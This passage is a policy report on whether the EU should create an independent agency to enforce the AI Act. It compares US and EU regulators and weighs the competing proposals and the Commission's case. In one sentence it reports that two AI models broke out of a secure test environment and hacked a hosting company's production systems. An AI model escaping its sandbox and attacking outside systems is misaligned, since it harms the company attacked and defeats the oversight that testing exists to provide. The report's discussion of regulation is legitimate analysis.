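# Independent regulators in the United States and the EU as models for a European AI agency: mandates, protection from removal, and capture

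## What an independent regulator is, and who oversees frontier AI in Europe today

An independent regulatory agency is a public body that applies rules to private firms and is legally protected, to some degree, from day-to-day political direction. Financial supervisors, competition authorities and nuclear safety commissions often take this form. Politicians still write the law and usually choose the agency's leaders, but they should not tell it which company to investigate or how to decide a case. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, cites the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's finding that western European governments often granted regulators independence to keep enforcement out of the political cycle and make it more credible.

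Europe has no independent regulator for artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws, enforces the rules for the most capable AI models through its AI Office. Some people want to give that job to an independent agency, while others think this would be premature or mistaken. Much of the evidence for this debate comes from older agencies in the United States and the EU, especially those that regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

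### Mandate, removal, capture and the knowledge gap

An agency's mandate consists of the tasks, goals and powers the law gives it. The mandate of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), for example, includes direct supervision of 40 complex cross-border financial groups and the power to fine them. A mandate can be narrow, or it can give the same officials several goals, which they then have to trade off against each other.

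Removal protection is a legal rule that an agency's leaders can be dismissed only for stated causes. The chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has this protection. According to Bruegel, the permitted grounds are serious misconduct and a sudden failure to meet the conditions of the job, such as permanent incapacity. Leaders without removal protection serve "at will", so a president or minister can dismiss them for any reason or none. A fixed term alone does not provide this protection, because it only sets when the appointment ends. A leader with a five-year term can still be dismissed in the second year unless the law also restricts dismissal.

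Regulatory capture happens when a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the firms it regulates over the public interest. This can happen without bribery, for example when officials hope for a job in the industry or hear from hardly anyone outside it. One safeguard is a waiting period, which might bar an inspector from joining an inspected company for two years after leaving public service. Protection from removal shields officials from pressure by politicians, so it reduces the influence of companies that lobby through a minister, but not of those that deal with the agency directly.

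The knowledge gap is the difference between what regulated companies know about a technology and what the regulator can establish for itself. An AI company knows which dangerous abilities its unpublished tests revealed, while the regulator knows only what the company hands over and what its own testers find. Every technical industry has this gap, but it is probably widest for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, because the companies are still discovering what their own products can do.

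### The American and European agencies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. The President nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Their five-year terms end in different years, so a new president cannot normally replace the whole commission at once. By statute, the President may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, but the White House has openly tested this limit since 2025.

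The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control. It is a useful example of a respected technical regulator that is not legally independent, because it is part of the Department of Transportation and its administrator has a five-year term but can be removed at will.

In the EU, the relevant type of body is the decentralised agency, which EU legislation sets up outside the Commission and which has its own legal personality. Four of these agencies come up repeatedly in the debate, and they differ a good deal in what they may decide.

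- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Cologne, certifies aircraft designs for the whole EU and is the nearest counterpart of the FAA.
- The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in Amsterdam, assesses new medicines. The Commission then grants or refuses the EU-wide authorisation, acting on the agency's scientific opinion.
- ESMA, in Paris, directly supervises credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. It can fine them.
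- AMLA, in Frankfurt, dates from June 2024 and should be fully operational about four years after that. Like ESMA, it can bypass national regulators and run its own investigations, and Bruegel describes both bodies as legally accountable only to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission creates executive agencies to run funding programmes and carry out administrative tasks on its behalf (Zenner and Koomen, 2026, *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*). Despite the similar name, they do not regulate anyone.

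### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, works largely as a product-safety law whose duties increase with the risk. National authorities supervise most of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or education. The Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028, but left the core duties of model developers in place. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended.

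The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A company based outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese one, is also a provider if it offers its model in the EU, and it must first appoint a representative established there. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on that company's model is a "downstream provider" of an AI system. The bank does not take on the model provider's duties just by using the model, and it may complain to the AI Office if it thinks the provider has broken the rules.

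Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under Article 53. It must

- keep technical documentation, including training and test results, ready for the AI Office;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that openly release a model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

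The relevant category for frontier AI is systemic risk, which covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, where the effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole could spread at scale. Nobody can determine this directly from a model, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it can change the threshold as the technology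 develops.

The compute threshold is a fairly crude proxy for what a model can do. A company can calculate how much computation went into a model before anyone has tested it, which is an advantage for a legal trigger. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in their capabilities. Another weakness is that the company does the calculation itself.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. These duties are broadly worded, and codes of practice that the AI Office helps to organise fill in some of the detail. A provider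 may rely on a code to show compliance until formal European standards exist. If it uses its own methods instead, it must show the Commission that they are adequate.

The Act's current wording leaves open to argument how far European officials may look into a laboratory's unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, and Article 2 exempts testing before market release more generally. Yet Article 55 obliges providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The question has practical importance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company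 that hosts AI models.

### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is a Commission department with no legal personality of its own. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the Office, but expressly preserves the Commission's freedom to organise its own services. The Commission can therefore restructure the Office, or move its head to another post, without asking the EU's legislators. The Office is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe.

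Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

An inquiry would normally start with a request for documents under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Before sending the request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the concern is systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Commission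 can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. This power addresses the knowledge gap most directly, but according to Stan, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the power took effect.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks a fine, as does one that withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion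 could be fined up to €600 million. The provider has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond to them, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Office also supervises some products built on the models. The original Act let it monitor and supervise an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the model it runs on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The July 2026 amendment gave the Office sole authority over these systems, with exceptions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the main exceptions, which include law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, where national authorities remain in charge. The Office also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

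The Office's powers over these systems are in some ways stronger than its powers over the models they are built on. Article 75a lets the Office carry out remote or on-site inspections and order a company to preserve data, and Article 75c adds penalty payments for each day the company fails to comply. The articles on models grant no express power to enter premises. An official investigating only a model has to rely on documents, dialogue and technical access, which work better when the company cooperates.

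### The question in dispute

No European AI agency exists. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, and to report by August 2029 on the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency. The Commission would thus be judging whether to give up some of its own powers. The debate has already begun, and in September 2026 Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported on a new expert paper in favour of an agency for the EU's digital rules. Any such plan must also respect the limits EU law sets on agencies' discretion.

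There are three positions on whether Europe needs an independent AI regulator. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and Koomen, a technology analyst, want an agency outside the Commission's current enforcement structure, with power to investigate and fine AI model providers. They think the Commission cannot police foreign companies while it negotiates trade and security with those companies' governments. Bruegel would create an independent agency for online platforms but keep AI Act enforcement inside the Commission for now, arguing that the rules are still changing and the Commission needs its experts in-house to revise them. Others argue that regulators like those for nuclear power and aviation are the wrong model for a general-purpose technology whose risks nobody can yet measure reliably.

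## The case for an independent European agency

Supporters of an independent agency object that the Commission does too many jobs at once. It proposes the EU's digital laws, enforces the most important ones, evaluates how well they have worked, and negotiates trade and security with the governments whose companies it investigates. Zenner and Koomen argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that this combination turns digital law into a bargaining chip.

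If the AI Office finds that an American company has withheld test results, the Commission decides on the fine. It may be asking the US government to lower tariffs on European cars at the same time, and could reduce or postpone the fine to help those talks. It could also avoid the problem by not opening such cases, which Zenner and Koomen consider the more insidious danger. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because there would be no finished decision to leak.

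The bias could also run the other way. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), Mario Mariniello writes that the Commission may be tempted to punish foreign companies too harshly, in the false belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. In his 2026 policy brief for Bruegel, he adds that the AI Act's "systemic risks" are still vague in practice, which leaves room to use them for political aims.

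The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities, argues that EU law often requires member states to keep their own regulators independent of both politicians and companies, but does not hold the Commission to the same standard when the Commission regulates. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) quotes a 2022 speech in which Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, said that the Commission could not enforce data protection law as it enforces the rules for online platforms, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reserves that task for an independent authority.

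The Commission can come under pressure from member states as well as foreign governments. It needs member states' votes to pass its laws, and CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) describes a conflict between the Commission's role as a "deal maker" with national governments and its duty to take them to court. In 2023 the Commission opened 529 new infringement cases against member states, the fewest in ten years. It says this is because cooperation often works better than litigation. A similar conflict could arise in AI if the Office were investigating Mistral, a French model developer, while the Commission needed France's support for the EU budget.

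### The Apple, Meta and Google fines

The evidence of political pressure comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers, to open their services to competitors. The Commission enforces the DMA against the same kind of company that the AI Office supervises. No comparable record exists yet for AI models, because the Commission gained its powers over them only in August 2026.

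On 23 April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) puts at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their personal data or pay. At the time, the United States was charging 25% tariffs on European steel, aluminium and cars, which the EU hoped to negotiate away, according to Fortune (2025).

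Only a press report supports the claim that the Commission delayed these decisions for the sake of trade talks. Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that the Commission had planned to announce them earlier in April and had told at least one of the companies when to expect the news. It then reportedly postponed the announcement shortly before the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met American officials in Washington. A Commission spokesperson replied that the technical work was complete but that the Commission had never announced a date. AppleInsider also reported that the EU denied holding up the fines for fear of reprisals. If the story is right, the postponement lasted a few weeks at most. The legal journal eucrim records that the White House still called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion".

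Later in 2025, MLex, a news service that covers regulators, reported a similar story about an antitrust case over Google's advertising technology. MLex said von der Leyen's staff had shelved the sanction at the last minute after Šefčovič opposed it. According to Euronews, he feared for the Turnberry Agreement, a fragile trade truce with the United States. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in that case in September 2025.

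The most serious allegation concerns Google's search engine and app store. The Commission opened DMA investigations into both in March 2024 and sent Google its preliminary findings a year later. In spring 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the competition department had planned a fine in the single-digit billions for March, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had personally postponed it. Check My Ads and 33 other civil society organisations expressed "grave concern" in an open letter but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the decision (Check My Ads, 2026). According to heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*, a second outlet, Capital Forum, published a similar report. The alleged motive comes from unnamed sources who, according to PPC Land, told the Austrian newspaper Der Standard that von der Leyen wanted to avoid antagonising President Trump further.

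On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The United States was preparing new tariffs at the time (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026).

In their blueprint, published five weeks later, Zenner and Koomen present von der Leyen's intervention as a fact and do not mention the July fine, which is the best evidence against the view that the Commission gave in. Still, the €890 million fine is well below the amount Handelsblatt had reported. Political pressure could explain the difference, but so could a mistaken leak or the changes Google had meanwhile proposed and begun to test. The Commission attributes the amount to the gravity, duration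 and recurrence of the breaches.

The critics can point to one documented fact, that the Commission decided these cases during trade disputes with the United States, and to several reports of delay. The Commission eventually fined the American companies in all three cases. The argument for an agency does not depend entirely on the reports, however. The College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, sets the amount of such a fine, as Euronews (2026) explained before the Google decision. The trade commissioner is a member of the College, so trade interests have a voice in the decision, whether or not he raised them in these cases. Mariniello points to a precedent from 2012, when the Commission gave in to trade threats and reversed its plan to extend the EU's emissions trading system to flights from outside Europe.

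### The blueprint for a Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner and Koomen propose that the EU first set up a forum, in 2027, where its existing bodies for data protection, platforms, AI, cybersecurity and competition would share information and write joint guidance. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote, and the forum could not issue orders. They do not expect it to relieve the political pressure, but want it to build trust and common methods before a Digital Enforcement Agency takes over enforcement during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period.

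Under this proposal, the EU would create the agency by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which has run EU funding programmes for health, digital technology, industry and space since 2021. Those programmes would move to other executive agencies. HaDEA already has offices in Brussels, an accounting system and experienced staff. The EU tends to reshuffle its executive agencies with each seven-year budget, and no group of specialists or national governments has a strong interest in keeping HaDEA as it is.

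Converting HaDEA would be a bigger legal step than the blueprint's summary suggests when it promises "No new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal, no treaty change debate." Executive agencies may not enforce rules against private companies, so the EU would have to pass a founding act that turns HaDEA into a decentralised agency, and amend the AI Act, the DMA and several other laws to transfer the powers. Governments and the European Parliament would therefore debate most of the questions that a new agency would raise. The conversion would still save some of the time and money needed to build an organisation, and supporters could present the plan as part of a budget reorganisation. Zenner and Koomen also think that AMLA's creation shows such a plan can satisfy the Meroni doctrine, the EU court rule that limits an agency's discretion.

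The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules, including which general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk. The agency would handle everything that follows: investigations, audits, inspections, fines and corrective measures. It could open a case on its own initiative, summon people for interviews and inspect companies. The AI Office has no express power to carry out such inspections when it supervises models.

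Keeping designation in the Commission respects its role in making policy but leaves those decisions open to political pressure. The Commission would still rule on a company's claim that its model is an exception to the compute threshold. A foreign government that could no longer ask for a smaller fine could instead ask for a favourable ruling, which would remove the model from the agency's strictest supervision.

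An executive board modelled on AMLA's would take the final decisions on infringements and fines. It would have a chair and five other full-time members from five different countries. A Commission representative would attend without a vote. The Commission would draw up a shortlist for the posts, the Parliament would approve the candidates and the Council, which represents national governments, would appoint them. Nobody holding political office or a Commission post at head-of-unit level or above could become chair. Candidates would also need at least six years in a senior national enforcement role. The grounds for dismissal would be the same as for ESMA's chair. Terms would last five years and be renewable once, but a chair who wanted a second term would still depend on the Commission's shortlist.

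The agency would be funded by budget lines that the Commission could not cut on its own and by fees from the companies it supervises. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, already imposes such a fee on the largest platforms and search engines. Zenner and Koomen put it at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, so a company with €20 billion in net income would pay €10 million. They would redirect this money from the Commission to the agency and add fees under laws that have none. The DSA formula would suit AI poorly, because a developer that makes a loss would owe nothing. A fee based on turnover would avoid this problem.

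The blueprint also covers outside experts, on whom any AI regulator will probably depend. These advisers would have to list their current and past commercial ties to supervised companies in a standing register, and wait before advising on a matter that affected a former client. An independent oversight board would hold a hearing on any substantiated complaint about a conflict of interest.

Zenner and Koomen calculate the agency's size from AMLA's ratio of about ten staff per supervised company. They count a company once in each area of work where it appears, so they count at least five companies four times.

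| Area of work | Main laws | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers and competition | DMA | 7 | 70 |
| Systemic risk and online safety | DSA | about 17–18 | 180 |
| General-purpose AI models and data processing | AI Act, Data Act, data protection law (GDPR) | about 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | parts of the DSA and GDPR | about 7–8 | 80 |

These figures add up to 470, within Zenner and Koomen's range of 450–500. The agency would have 140 posts for AI models and data, compared with the 36 people Stan counted in the AI Act evaluation unit in July 2026, although some of the 140 would work on data protection and cloud services. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units, but this number includes planned posts that the Commission has yet to fill. The ratio comes from the supervision of financial firms, and Zenner and Koomen do not separately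 estimate how many people it takes to test a frontier model.

Proponents want the agency to have a large staff because they doubt that occasional fines change much. Google reportedly needed only about two weeks of business to earn back a €2.4 billion antitrust fine. Joint teams of agency staff and national officials would therefore supervise each company continuously, and each stage of a case would have a legal deadline. If the agency missed a deadline, it would have to notify the oversight board. After further delay, the case could go to a board of appeal, which could set a binding completion date.

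Zenner and Koomen concede that their proposed agency would combine strong powers with limited Commission oversight, and that its design reduces this constitutional tension but does not remove it. In the long term, they want to change the EU treaties to give independent enforcers a firmer legal basis. This would require the agreement of all 27 member states, and Zenner and Koomen call its political prospects an open question.

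### The CERRE and Bruegel proposals

CERRE's agency would have a similar remit but a different structure. In one version, it would take over all the Commission's direct enforcement powers under the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. National digital regulators would handle complaints and supervise smaller firms. The model is eurozone banking, where the European Central Bank supervises the significant banks through joint teams with national authorities. CERRE would build the agency by combining two existing bodies in which national regulators meet, one for digital services and one for telecoms.

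The biggest difference is the role of national regulators in decisions. A small executive board would run CERRE's agency, but a management board of the heads of the national regulators would take part in key decisions. The heads would act in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their authorities. Their involvement would bring in experience from across Europe and might make national governments less hostile. It could also bring back the national interests that the agency is meant to escape, for example if a regulator from a country that hosts many technology companies had a say in cases against those companies.

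CERRE's funding calls for some caution. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes its 2026 paper. CERRE's book on the same theme, by Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli (2026), in *Charting a European Path to Competitiveness*, had support or input from Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Qualcomm, among others. Several of these companies would come under the proposed agency, as Zenner and Koomen point out in a footnote. CERRE says it works with strict academic independence and that its members bear no responsibility for the contents. The companies' involvement still makes it harder to treat the proposal as a purely outside judgement of what would restrain them, though they may simply prefer one predictable regulator to dozens of inconsistent ones, which would be a legitimate reason to support it.

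Mariniello's 2025 article argues briefly for the principle and does not set out a detailed plan. Like Zenner and Koomen, he would leave designation with the Commission and give the authority the power to find breaches, impose sanctions and audit algorithms. He thinks this would strengthen the EU's position against trade threats, since the Commission could no longer offer softer enforcement in return for a better deal. He also sees two drawbacks. More autonomy may mean less accountability, and an agency outside the Commission would have less influence over new laws, which could make those laws worse. In 2025 he judged the political pressure serious enough to outweigh both. In his 2026 brief he was more cautious about moving AI Act enforcement.

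The three proposals are partly connected. Zenner and Koomen thank Mariniello and CERRE's Zach Meyers for discussions, while CERRE cites Mariniello and an earlier blueprint that Zenner co-wrote. The agreement between the proposals shows that the idea has support among specialists who talk to each other, but it is weaker evidence that people working independently have reached the same conclusion.

### Earlier calls for a regulator

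The idea of a European digital regulator is much older than the current dispute. CERRE traces it to the 1994 Bangemann report, which advised EU leaders on the information society, and also finds it in former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the single market. According to Euronews, Brussels and national capitals opposed the idea in the past because they did not want to give up powers, and governments did not want to pay for a costly new body.

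A separate set of proposals, based on how industries with dangerous products are regulated, appeared in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them, and ways to enforce compliance. It considered options including a supervisory authority with enforcement powers and a licensing system. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. It proposed requiring developers to show a regulator that a model was safe enough before releasing it, as drug companies do with a new medicine.

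EU legislators adopted some of these ideas in the AI Act of 2024, including notification, testing and incident reporting for the most capable models. They did not adopt a licence, so a developer can release a model in Europe without prior official approval. They also gave enforcement to the Commission instead of a new agency. Zenner and Koomen propose an agency that would enforce the AI Act's existing duties, but they do not propose to bring back the licence.

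## The case for keeping enforcement inside the European Commission

Mariniello, an economist who generally favours independent regulators, makes the fullest argument for leaving AI enforcement with the Commission. In his March 2026 brief for Bruegel, he recommended a separate agency for the DSA but advised against one for the AI Act for now. He accepts that political pressure on the Commission has grown and can distort enforcement, but he argues that the drawbacks of moving AI enforcement out would currently outweigh the benefits.

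Mariniello compares three laws that the Commission enforces. The DMA grew out of the Commission's antitrust cases, and its enforcers benefit from working alongside the officials who handle competition and mergers. An agency would lose that connection, and two bodies might charge the same company for the same conduct. The DSA attracts the most political pressure because its opponents in the United States and some in Europe regard it as censorship. It is also the most settled of the three laws. Its text is broad, and the Commission fills in the detail through guidelines on matters such as elections and the protection of minors, so an agency would have a fairly stable set of rules to apply.

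Enforcement of the AI Act would be legally easier to hand over than enforcement of the DMA, since the Act works mostly as product regulation and leaves the enforcer less discretion. But Mariniello thinks its rules are too unstable for that. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained nothing on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added provisions on them in a rush after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it had begun to apply. If legislators keep failing to anticipate the technology, they will have to keep revising the law.

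The AI Office helps to draft the Commission's proposals as well as enforcing the Act. For example, its evaluators might find that a developer's most dangerous experiments happen before release, where the Act's research exemption makes the developer's duties unclear. Today they can use that finding directly to help draft a better rule. If they worked for an agency, the Commission would have to consult them from outside or hire its own experts. Mariniello expects that the quality of the Commission's proposals would then fall significantly. The loss would probably be worse in AI than in most fields, because the Office has so few specialists to divide between two institutions.

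Mariniello also found no evidence that the Commission had enforced any of the three laws incorrectly. For AI models this finding carries very little weight, because the Commission's enforcement powers began five months after he wrote. Even for the DMA and DSA, he had only three infringement decisions to examine. He also points out that failures to act are hard to prove. In August 2025 the social network X gave the Commission a risk assessment that did not mention that its Grok model could be used to make sexualised deepfakes, and in January 2026 such images spread widely on the platform. An outsider cannot easily tell whether officials should have acted on the omission. The lack of evidence is a reason for caution about an expensive reorganisation, but it does not show that the Commission withstands pressure.

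### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which became law four months after Mariniello's brief, partly tests his claim that the rules are unstable. The EU was able to revise the Act quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026. But legislators did not change the core duties of model developers in this first revision, even though they had added those provisions in a hurry. This weakens Mariniello's argument as it applies to frontier AI.

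More changes may follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Commission's digital package as the first step in a longer programme, and a wider "fitness check" of the EU's digital laws as the second. Officials have only just begun to enforce the rules on models, and they may discover gaps as they do.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed who enforces the rules for AI systems, mostly in the AI Office's favour. The Office already supervised systems built on a provider's own model, and it now also supervises those built on a model from the same corporate group. A company therefore cannot avoid the Office by developing its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. The Office also supervises companies in the group when they use such a system themselves. Other users, such as banks and hospitals, remain under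 national supervision.

In these cases, the new articles let the Office make a company's promises legally binding and close the investigation, then reopen it if the company breaks them. The Office can also recover its costs from a company that has violated the rules, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that defy it. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision must report serious incidents to it directly. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it but must entrust the work to notified bodies, the organisations that already certify products under EU law.

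Legislators strengthened the Office without making it independent. They wrote in the preamble that the Commission should give it "adequate human, financial and technical resources", but did not specify a number of staff. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the additional powers provided they came with enough resources, and warned against replacing one bottleneck with another.

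### The Commission's own arguments

During the negotiations, national officials asked the Commission whether the Office would be independent enough for its new role and whether it would become an agency. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to those officials in December, says that the new powers "do not require transition into an agency". The Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws without one. The Commission also reads the Act's independence requirement as applying only to the authorities that member states designate. On this reading, the requirement does not cover the Office, although the Office has the powers of such an authority. This may be legally correct, but it shows only that the Act does not require the Office to be independent, not whether an independent body would enforce the Act better.

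The Commission argues on practical grounds that one institution can coordinate several laws. This could be useful in cases like Grok, where a model built into a social network raises questions under both the AI Act and the DSA. According to the presentation, cooperation "is ensured" because the Commission enforces both. Under the final Omnibus, however, officials should use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Zenner and Koomen add that the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes. The agency they propose would also enforce both laws, so it would keep the advantage of having one enforcer, but it would lose the closeness between enforcement and lawmaking that Mariniello cares about.

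The Commission estimated that it would need 53 additional full-time staff for its new supervision of AI systems, 15 of whom it could redeploy internally. National authorities would together need 117 to do the same work. This is a good argument for supervising AI systems centrally instead of in 27 member states. It gives little reason to choose the Commission over an agency, because an agency would avoid the same duplication, though it would also have to pay for its own management and administration.

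### The defence of national regulators

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments on a February draft of the Omnibus. Several governments objected to the Office's wider role, though Spain did not.

Estonia called the proposal's compatibility with national supervisory powers "legally questionable" and asked why national authorities would not be enough. Ireland, where most of the large American platforms have their European base, wanted no further centralisation until the EU had assessed how well the DSA's division of labour was working. Germany supported central supervision of systems made by developers of systemic-risk models, but not where it would displace specialised authorities such as financial supervisors. Germany also thought it arbitrary to choose the supervisor by who had developed the model rather than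 by how risky the system was. The Netherlands feared that the Office would lack expertise in the fields where people use AI, and that nobody could step in if it declined to act.

The governments won some concessions, including the exceptions for financial institutions, law enforcement and the courts. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses. That only partly meets the Dutch concern, because the national authority still cannot take over the case.

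These governments were defending their own regulators, and most of their objections would apply equally to a European agency. Austria's objection also counts against the Commission, because it argued that an EU authority could not supervise AI in policing, migration or the courts, especially one that "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions".

The national objection is weaker for frontier models because the Commission already has exclusive power over them. An agency that took over only this task would take nothing from national regulators. The agency Zenner and Koomen propose would also handle some cross-border data protection cases, where national authorities could lose power. Governments are not united against the general idea, however. Bruegel reports that ministers from 13 member states discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025.

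### How long an agency takes to build, and what it costs

The most useful recent example is the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which should take about four years to set up, until mid-2028. A task force inside the Commission's financial services department has been finding premises and recruiting staff. AMLA should eventually employ just over 400 people, about half of them in direct supervision.

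Using AMLA as a guide, Mariniello estimates that a DSA agency would need 200–250 staff for the 21 platforms and search engines then on the Commission's list, and would take three to four years to set up once legislators had amended the law. Transferring existing teams would help; the EU created its chemicals agency partly by moving experts from the Commission's research centre to Finland. But the Commission would have to keep investigating AI companies throughout the transition while many of its investigators prepared to leave for the new agency, and a company under investigation could benefit from the disruption.

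A new agency would also need funding. The AI Act imposes no supervisory fee on model providers, so the money would have to come from a new fee or the EU budget. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that governments are reluctant to fund reforms that cost money now but bring benefits later, and that eight member states faced EU procedures over excessive deficits in 2024. They also report that the Commission has 76% fewer staff than it needs to supervise companies under the DMA. If AI enforcement is similarly understaffed, much of an agency's cost would be money the Commission should be spending anyway.

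### The reviews under Article 112

The AI Act already has a timetable for reconsidering who should enforce it. The Omnibus did not alter the relevant article, and Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act sets three deadlines for the Commission:

- By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must publish a review of the whole Act. This must assess the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency "to resolve any identified shortcomings".
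- By 2 August 2031, it must assess enforcement again in light of the first years of experience, with a proposal on the need for an agency "where appropriate".

This order fits the case for waiting, because the Commission would first find out whether the Office can do its job with more people and stronger powers, and consider replacing it only if problems remained. By the 2029 deadline it would have three years of enforcement to examine. It must take the views of Parliament and the Council into account, but the Act does not oblige it to propose an agency at any stage. The 2031 review also gives it a convenient reason to put off the decision in 2029.

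The wait could also be much longer than the dates suggest. If the Commission proposes an agency in August 2029, legislators take two years to agree, and the agency takes as long to build as AMLA, it would be fully operational in 2035. If the Commission waits for the 2031 review, that date becomes 2037. Two years of negotiation is longer than the Omnibus took but shorter than the three years legislators spent on the AI Act.

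### The reply from supporters of an agency

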